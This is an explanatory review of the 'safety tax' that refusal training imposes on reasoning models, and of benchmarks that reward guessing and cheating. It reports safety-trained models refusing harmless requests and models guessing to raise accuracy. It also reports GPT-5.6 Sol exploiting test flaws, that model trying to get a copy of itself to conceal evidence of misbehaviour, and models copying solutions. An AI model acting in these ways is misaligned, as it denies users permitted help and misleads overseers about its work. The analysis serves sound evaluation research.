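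## Refusal training on reasoning models, one dataset and several training methods

Training a model to reason often makes it more likely to help with harmful requests, so developers may add another round of training to make it refuse them. In 2025, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology measured how much reasoning ability models lost in that round and named the loss the safety tax. Other groups have since trained models on the same or similar refusals with different methods, and most of their models lost far less reasoning ability.

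### The experiment that named the safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had built from a Qwen chat model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The training made five passes through the data and could change every parameter.

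The group tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they made, the model's reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal follows. SafeChain, an older dataset, has long and varied reasoning before the refusal.

The reasoning benchmarks were AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA (doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

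| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score almost in half. The model then scored lower than the chat model it came from, so the refusals had more than undone the gains from its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the chat model had. Huang and colleagues concluded that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

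"Unavoidable" is too strong for evidence from one training method, and the group said that reinforcement learning might give different results. One of their comparisons shows no trade-off. They trained LIMO-32B, another reasoning model built from the same chat model, on SafeChain. Its GPQA score fell from 49.5 to 41.4 and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5. The training made the model worse on both measures, which left it below the Pareto frontier.

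Training a DeepSeek reasoning model on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by only one point, but also reduced harmful answers less than it had for s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues guessed that the score fell so little because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled the model's own output. A later group based a training method on this guess.

The DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight processors. In Leike's terms, it had a very large performance tax and a development tax close to zero. A company with a valuable model could afford to spend more on development.

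### Training that changes fewer directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal examples but restricted what training could change. A language model consists largely of matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary "full" fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W separately. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers first developed to save memory, leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

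W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the update, and the constant α scales it. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers, while rank-1 fine-tuning trains only 8,000.

A rank-1 update to W adds one fixed pattern to the output, in proportion to how strongly a particular pattern is present in the input. It has no effect on inputs that lack the input pattern. If the input pattern learned in training distinguishes harmful requests, the update should barely affect mathematics problems. Xue and Mirzasoleiman had reason to hope for this because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can largely control whether it refuses.

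Full fine-tuning changed the model's weights in far more than one direction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, which divides the total squared size of a change by its squared size in its strongest direction. The stable rank is close to 1 when a change is almost entirely in one direction, and 10 when it is equally strong in ten directions. In most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, the changes from full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that most of these changes did nothing for safety and disturbed weights that the model needed for reasoning.

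The comparison of full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA used three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on AIME24, GPQA and two coding benchmarks. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The 14-billion-parameter model still did slightly worse on coding and AIME24, and the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME24, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Higher ranks did not give a better balance between safety and reasoning. Changing 16 of the 48 layers was usually enough, provided they were in the middle of the network.

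The models, examples and tests were the same, so the difference between the two results came from letting training update all the model's weights, rather than from safety training itself. The LoRA runs went through the examples ten times instead of five. The extra passes may have helped safety, but they can hardly explain why the model lost less of its ability. Both methods used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) as Huang and colleagues. A lower rate might also have reduced the damage from full fine-tuning.

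Some of the measured loss in reasoning may also have come from refusals, which reasoning tests mark as wrong answers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman observed that the fully fine-tuned models often refused coding tasks. The standard version of the coding tests hides these refusals by supplying the opening words of each answer, which pushes the model into writing code. Those words also make reasoning models skip their reasoning, which lowers the baseline scores. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the opening words, and they suspect that these words explain why SafeChain reported surprisingly low coding scores before safety training and high ones afterwards.

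A model that refuses a coding task is no more useful than one that cannot do it. But training on a few examples of harmless requests with proper answers may correct the refusals, while restoring lost ability may require new reasoning training.

### When a low-rank update should work

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simplified case in which each skill is a linear map from inputs to outputs, and the old skill (reasoning) and the new one (refusing) depend on separate directions in the input. They prove that full fine-tuning, if it runs until it can improve no further, teaches the model the new skill perfectly but makes it completely forget the old one, with an average squared error at least as high as that of a model that always outputs zero.

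The cause is a little random noise in the new skill's data, in the directions that the old skill uses. If training can change the whole model, it can reduce the error slightly by making the model stop responding to those directions entirely, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

A low-rank update has no capacity to spare for such changes. If the new skill needs rank r_new and the developer allows a rank r at least that large, then

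error on the old skill ≤ C · (r − r_new) / D + a negligible term

where D is the stable rank of the old skill's own map, a measure of how many directions it uses. Suppose refusing needs rank 1, the developer allows rank 4 and D is 100. The error is then at most about 3% of C. If D is only 1.2, the bound guarantees nothing, and in a simulation with that value no choice of rank worked for both skills.

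LoRA should therefore protect a complicated skill better than a simple one. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without reasoning training, and measured how well it still followed instructions. LoRA no longer offered a good balance between refusal and instruction following. They consider this consistent with the theory because, in their view, following instructions is simpler than reasoning.

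*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports the opposite for a larger chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. LoRA made the model much safer with little effect on its general abilities, while full fine-tuning damaged them. The models and tests were different, so the results don't refute the theory, but they do show that a lack of reasoning training is not enough on its own to make LoRA fail. The claim that D is larger for reasoning than for instruction-following is still an intuition, and measuring both in real models would make the theory easier to judge.

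### Rewriting the refusals

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, by Yingsha Xie and colleagues, addresses the earlier guess about familiar examples. Its method keeps full fine-tuning but changes the data. Before training, the model restates the reasoning and answer in each example in its own words. If a restatement is too long or comments on the task instead of performing it, the researchers use the original text.

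They tested s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the original experiment, on GPQA, MATH500, school arithmetic and questions from 14 academic subjects. The table also includes runs with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the model's weights at low precision.

| Training on DirectRefusal | Average reasoning score | Average share of safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3% |
| Original examples, full fine-tuning | 18.5 | 99.5% |
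| Rewritten examples, full fine-tuning | 48.7 | 96.3% |
| Original examples, QLoRA | 58.0 | 38.3% |
| Rewritten examples, QLoRA | 59.2 | 98.7% |

Training on the original examples lowered the average score by 39.3 points. Rewriting the examples recovered 30.2 of those points, about 77%, but safety was slightly lower. Combining the rewritten examples with a low-rank update eliminated the loss on this average.

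Training on the original examples with QLoRA did not change safety at all. This is surprising because Xue and Mirzasoleiman had made models safe with the same examples and a low-rank update. A likely reason is that Xie and colleagues used a learning rate only a fifth as high for QLoRA, so training may hardly have changed the model.

Much of the training also seems to have been unnecessary. Ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to raise the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. In another experiment, the model's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the researchers added examples.

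Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to examples that differ from the model's own writing. They found that models whose answers to mathematics problems had drifted further from the original answers also scored lower. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model that stops working through problems will both write different text and get them wrong. Better evidence comes from their experiment with 600 examples, in which raising the share they had rewritten from none to all increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

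However, rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces one repeated sentence with varied reasoning. On STAR-1, a dataset that already contains careful reasoning about safety policies, rewriting raised the average score by only 3.4 points. The improvement on DirectRefusal may therefore have come partly from the added reasoning and not only from familiar wording. *ThinkSafe* (2026), in which the model also generates its own safety examples, reports favourable results, but it too changes the wording and the reasoning together.

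*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers trained four reasoning models on several kinds of refusal, and each training set contained 1,000 refusals and 100 full answers to harmless requests. The refusals in one set had no reasoning, and those in another included reasoning that followed a template for checking the request against eight categories of harm. GPT-4o, a model from a different company, wrote the template examples, so their wording differed from that of the models being trained.

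The table gives average scores on two mathematics tests and one coding test, followed by the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers.

| Model | Before | Refusals without reasoning | Refusals with template reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 / 63.3% | 58.4 / 63.3% | 57.4 / 4.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 / 60.0% | 44.3 / 34.7% | 45.3 / 7.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 / 60.0% | 66.8 / 1.3% | 79.0 / 2.7% |
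| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 / 52.0% | 54.4 / 26.7% | 74.8 / 2.7% |

Training on the template examples lowered scores by at most two points, even though another model had written them. Unfamiliar wording is therefore not enough to cause a large loss. Training on refusals without reasoning caused two large losses, and it improved the 32-billion-parameter model's safety much less than the template examples did. It left the smallest model's average scores unchanged, but only because it had no effect on that model's safety either.

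Those two large losses were also on different kinds of problem. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on coding but kept nearly all of its accuracy in mathematics. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH500 but improved slightly on coding. A general loss of reasoning ability should have lowered both scores for each model. The models seem more likely to have learned to skip their reasoning on some kinds of question, though the scores alone cannot prove it.

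Zhang and colleagues also found that more reasoning can make a model less safe. In some training examples, the reasoning rejects a harmful request but shows uncertainty about its framing, such as an instruction to play a character who has no rules. Removing these examples, along with other risky ones, lowered the success rate of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model from 45% to 21%. Removing only the other risky examples did not help.

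### The effect of a 5,000-token limit

Xie and colleagues allowed each model 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning and answer together, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman allowed 32,768. A reasoning model that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no credit, even if it would have reached the right one.

Some results suggest that this happened. On the questions from 14 academic subjects, s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 57.4%. Reaching the limit is a simpler and more plausible explanation for this gap than reasoning training destroying half of the model's knowledge. On AIME24, the larger s1.1-32B solved 8 of 30 problems under the limit, compared with 12 in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, although a difference of four problems could also be sampling noise.

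A length limit usually lowers the score of the model that reasons longest the most, and here that is probably the one without safety training. For example, this model might be able to solve 85 of 100 problems but score only 65 because 20 of its solutions run past the limit. If it reasons more briefly after safety training and solves 60, all within the limit, the measured tax is 5 points but the real tax is 25. The 9.1 points that remained after rewriting could therefore be an underestimate. If safety training instead made the model reason at greater length, the measured tax would be too high. Counting each model's unfinished answers would show whether the tax was underestimated or overestimated.

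The limit does not explain the drop to 18.5. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 81.0% on the school arithmetic problems, so the limit left enough room to solve most of them. After training on the original examples, it scored 26.6%.

Other differences between test procedures can be just as large. Xie and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment on s1.1-32B with the same dataset, learning rate and number of passes. The GPQA score after training was about 35% in both experiments, but on MATH500 Huang and colleagues measured a fall of 43 points and Xie and colleagues a fall of 18. That gap is larger than the loss that remained after rewriting.

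### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the training data stays close to the model's usual style. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on several reasoning models. It found that reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning improved safety unevenly and weakened reasoning.

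Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, added a direct protection for reasoning. They train on safety and reasoning problems together and calculate a gradient for each, g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² · g_r

If g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−3, 4), the safety step would undo progress on reasoning, so the formula changes g_s to (0, 4). If g_s is (3, 4), the two gradients don't conflict, and the formula leaves g_s unchanged. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the overlap in both cases. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the corrected safety gradient does not reduce the reasoning reward.

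Safety improved greatly in tests on three DeepSeek models, and the average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge barely changed. It went from 45.9 to 47.4 for the smallest model, from 65.5 to 64.8 for the middle one and from 73.4 to 73.8 for the largest. Some individual scores fell, however. The middle model, with 7 billion parameters, dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

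These comparisons also have a baseline problem, because the safety-trained models had received extra practice in mathematics and coding that the original models had not. A gain from the practice could cancel a loss from the safety training. A fair baseline would be a model with the same practice but no safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues use that baseline in their mathematical analysis but not in these tests. When they left out the practice problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500 and 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 92.8% and 39.8% for the original model. So safety training reduced performance, at least in coding, and the practice made up for part of the loss.

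The projection contributed only a little. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.5 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that rewarded the model only for safe answers lowered its average score by less than four points. These losses are small compared with those from DirectRefusal, although the models and tests were different.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always work so well. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. The model then solved ten fewer of 200 mathematics problems, and its rate of unsafe responses fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%.

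Latif and colleagues' own method did better with only 30 training prompts. In each round it makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers and moves the model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well, while also pulling them back towards their starting values. The unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer problem than before. Latif and colleagues caution that the two methods used different amounts of data and that they ran each only once, so the result cannot show which algorithm is better. But the model did become somewhat safer with almost no loss in its score on one mathematics test.

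### Harmless requests that the models refuse

Most of the original loss in reasoning scores therefore appears to have come from fixed refusals and unrestricted fine-tuning. Low-rank updates and SAVeR² mostly kept reasoning close to its original level. The remaining loss was larger when Xie and colleagues used full fine-tuning on rewritten examples. The average score of s1.1-7B still fell by 9.1 points with DirectRefusal, 13.7 with STAR-1 and 15.5 with R1-ACT, another dataset that includes reasoning about harm. But reasoning tests contain few questions that look dangerous, so they largely miss over-refusal.

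Huang and colleagues, Xue and Mirzasoleiman, and Latif and colleagues did not measure it with a separate test. One of Huang and colleagues' example harmful questions asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. A language student might ask the same question, but answering it lowers a model's safety score.

Several other groups used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as one asking how to kill a computer process. The table shows how many of these prompts the models refused. Xie and colleagues reported the figures for s1.1-7B, and *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reported those for SafePATH and STAR-1. Zhang and colleagues tested template reasoning, and Sun, Liu and colleagues tested SAVeR².

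| Safety training | Model | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, original examples | s1.1-7B | 0% | 50.2% |
| R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests | s1.1-7B | 0% | 18.8% |
| SafePATH | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.6% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| Template reasoning, with harmless requests | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| SAVeR² without a reward for answering harmless requests | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3% | 42% |
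| SAVeR² with that reward | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3% | 10% |

Over-refusal also depends heavily on the training method. It was lowest when training included harmless requests that the model should answer. Xie and colleagues found this within a single dataset. When they trained on ten harmful examples from R1-ACT and no harmless ones, the model refused 56% of the prompts instead of 19%. The result for template reasoning may slightly understate over-refusal, because the harmless requests in its training data also came from XSTest, though they were different from those in the test.

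Xie and colleagues report over-refusal figures only for the original examples, not the rewritten ones. A model trained on the rewritten examples could keep its reasoning score and still refuse many harmless requests.

SAVeR² shows how difficult it is to combine results. The 7-billion-parameter model with the well-preserved reasoning appears to be the version trained without a reward for answering harmless requests, which refused 42% of the XSTest prompts, because their safety scores match to two decimal places. Adding the reward lowered the average refusal rate on three such tests from 47.7% to 22.3%, but it also lowered the average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. Before any safety training, the model had refused 4.7%.

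## Benchmarks that reward guessing and cheating

Reasoning tests give no marks for refusing a harmless question, and most give none for "I don't know". A model trained to say this when it is unsure can therefore score lower than one that guesses, even if both have learned the same facts. Some coding tests also reward models that cheat, or fail correct solutions. In each case the target is faulty, as it was with the biased guesses about school students. Askell and colleagues count honesty as part of alignment, so any points a model loses by being honest would appear as an alignment tax.

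### Why accuracy favours guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because of the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for no answer. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, then

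expected score for answering = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

Answering "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing has a better expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, so a model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would gain about ten points and make about 3,640 false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a question has a right answer and the test grades only right or wrong, admitting ignorance is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer.

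A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each one costs L points, answering is worthwhile only when

p − (1 − p) · L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point per mistake, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. To set a threshold t, the examiner deducts t / (1 − t) points for each mistake.

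Suppose two models can each reliably answer 50 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The honest model answers only those 50 and scores 50. The other model also guesses at the rest and scores about 60, so honesty appears to lower the score by about 10 points. If each wrong answer loses a point, the honest model still scores 50, but the guessing model's roughly 40 mistakes reduce its score to about 20.

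Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. One of the nine was GPQA, the science test that Huang and colleagues used to measure the safety tax. On a 100-question test with four options per question, a model that leaves 20 questions blank scores about five points lower than one that guesses at random on those 20. This penalty probably explains little of the safety tax, because DirectRefusal trained models to refuse harmful requests rather than to admit ignorance. It matters more for training that aims at honesty.

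### Two models on the same factual questions

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which helps distinguish models that guess from models that admit they don't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the results for two of the company's small reasoning models. The last column adds the score each would get with a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer.

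| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The newer model could have matched o4-mini's accuracy by guessing at the questions it declined and getting about 4% of them right. A penalty of 0.05 points for each wrong answer would have given it the higher score.

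OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty, so a two-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence about the models' knowledge. Such faults are far too few to explain the 49-point difference in wrong answers.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the two models again with the scoring rule written into each question. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, was then more accurate than o4-mini. It had therefore been less accurate before because it declined to answer, not because it knew less.

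These two models differ in many ways besides how often they guess, so comparing them cannot measure an alignment tax. To measure one, researchers need to compare the same model with and without a method that makes it more honest.

### The same model with and without a check for hallucinations

Kalai and colleagues ran such an experiment on four leading models. In their method, the model answers a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines.

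The table shows results for questions that did not mention how wrong answers would be scored. The share of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

| Model | Right, without / with check | Wrong, without / with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 61% | 28% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 42% | 44% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 36% | 47% / 15% |
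| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 34% | 30% / 20% |

The check lowers accuracy by 3 to 13 points, but it removes roughly two to four wrong answers for every right one it loses. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, all four models score higher with the check. Gemini 3 Pro scores higher with it as long as the penalty is more than about half a point.

The researchers then told the models how they would score the answers, which they call an "open rubric". When they announced a penalty of 1, the check again raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. When they announced no penalty and asked for a best guess, the check raised every model's accuracy by one or two points.

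Despite that last result, declining to answer may still have a downside. The models were not supposed to decline when there was no penalty, so the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. The check also has a model do three pieces of work per question instead of one. In Leike's terms, this extra computing is an alignment tax, and the accuracy scores do not include it.

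Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was 37% on the ordinary questions and 46% on the same questions when the instructions asked it to guess if unsure. The ordinary test therefore missed nine points of accuracy that the model could reach by answering more often. The instruction changed the accuracy of the other three models by at most one point, so researchers cannot correct for guessing by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

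### Choosing a penalty

A penalty for wrong answers can also reward useless models. With a penalty of 1, both of OpenAI's small models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. It would also have beaten all four leading models when Kalai and colleagues announced penalties of 3 and 9 and did not use the check. The researchers attributed these negative scores to overconfidence, since the models had been told the rule and still answered too often. But a safety method that made a model decline every question would have raised its score in those tests.

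No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that a false statement about how many people a lift can carry is more dangerous than a false expansion of an acronym. Stating the scoring rule in the test avoids having to agree on one penalty, because the test then measures whether a model can adjust to whatever rule applies. They concede that this makes the test less like ordinary use, where people rarely say how confident they want a model to be. Their three categories (correct, wrong and no answer) also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful than either a confident error or no answer.

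These are good reasons to publish the shares of right, wrong and missing answers alongside any combined score. Readers can then apply the penalty that fits their use, and see whether a model that lost five points of accuracy gave more wrong answers or declined more questions.

### One model with three time horizons

A model can also raise its score by cheating. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids.

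METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). The result depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

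| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate at least 24-fold, to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

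METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and their wide range reflects poorly on both the model and the test. METR believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR did not compare GPT-5.6 Sol with a version trained not to cheat, so its figures do not measure an alignment tax. But they show how unstable the baseline in such a comparison could be. If an honest version had a time horizon of 40 hours, honesty would seem to have more than tripled the model's time horizon against a baseline of 11.3 hours, but to have cut it by about 85% against a baseline of 270 hours.

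### What an honest model appears to pay

In a simpler example that separates the effects, two models each solve the same 60 of 100 coding tasks properly. The honest model fails the other 40. The second model passes 15 of those by cheating and fails the remaining 25.

| Treatment of the 15 tasks | Cheating model | Honest model | Apparent cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cheating as success | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
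| Discard them for the cheating model only | 71% | 60% | 11 points |
| Discard them for both models | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| Count cheating as failure | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The honest model appears to lose 15 points by not cheating, although it is just as good at programming. Discarding the cheating attempts separately for each model only partly corrects this, because the cheating model is then graded on 85 tasks and the honest one on all 100. The cheating model often cannot solve the discarded tasks properly, so removing them inflates its score.

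Counting cheating as failure gives the right answer here, but it can also give the wrong one. When a model cheats on a task, we don't learn whether it could have solved the task properly. Suppose the second model would have solved six of the 15 tasks if cheating had been impossible. It could then solve 66 tasks properly, six more than the honest model, but the usual rule of counting cheating as failure hides this difference. Retesting both models after closing the loopholes would reveal it.

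Changing the instructions might also help. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two laboratories could measure different performance losses from the same safety method because only one told its models not to exploit the test.

All of these rules also depend on reviewers catching the cheating. If they notice only ten of the 15 cases, the second model scores 65% under the usual rule, and the honest model still appears five points less capable. Missed cheating can also flatter safety training, if the training teaches a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. Suppose the model cheats on 15 tasks both before and after training, and reviewers catch every case before but none after. Its score rises from 60% to 75%, and the training seems to have made it both more honest and more capable. METR has a related worry that future models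 with fewer visible faults may only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

A coding benchmark with faulty tests can produce a misleading score even when the model doesn't cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on real bugs in open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of the bug and the code from before the repair. Its solution counts only if it passes hidden tests, which check that the bug is fixed and that the rest of the code still works. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed those with obvious problems.

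OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests called a new function by a particular name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
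- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages amount to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that repaired every bug correctly but failed those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so problems with the tests may have accounted for most of the gap between that score and 100%.

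A model can still pass a faulty test if its training data included the original repair. The projects are public, and developers often train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious after its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not clearly call for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced that setting. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks.

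Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of the SWE-bench score. Ordinary RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several tasks. If a safety method made a model forget such details, its SWE-bench score could fall even if it were no worse at programming. A researcher who saw only the score would record an alignment tax of up to 6.2 points.

The audit was better at finding tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Tasks whose tests accept faulty work would rarely be among them.

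### Errors in both directions

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the findings. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming that 200 were broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

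Many of the faults were again overly strict tests or incomplete descriptions, and some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. But this audit also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this fault most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agents' review put the share at 4.1%.

The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests or knowledge of the original repairs could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already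 dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records instead of working them out.

Neither audit compared a safety-trained model with the same model before that training, so nobody knows whether these faults make the alignment tax look larger or smaller. For example, suppose 30 of 100 tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, and a model solves 80% of the other 70 before safety training and 70% afterwards. It passes 56 tasks before and 49 after, so the measured tax is 7 percentage points, although its success rate on the valid tasks fell by 10.

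Suppose the original model also passes ten of the broken tasks because it remembers the published repairs, and safety training makes it forget them. The measured tax becomes 17 points. If safety training instead makes the model stop working early on ten tasks with lenient tests, it may still pass them, and then the benchmark won't measure that loss.

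## Refusal filters and delayed releases, costs that remain in deployed models

Some costs of making a model safe remain even with better tests. Companies that offer models to the public still refuse some harmless requests, spend computing power on checking answers and sometimes delay releases. Better filters have reduced some of these costs, and the size of the rest depends partly on the baseline used for comparison, but they are still real costs to users and developers.

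### How a classifier screens requests and answers

A filter checks a model's inputs and outputs, whereas refusal training changes the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It consists of two classifiers, both language models trained for this task. One reads the user's request. The other estimates, after every token the main model writes, how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

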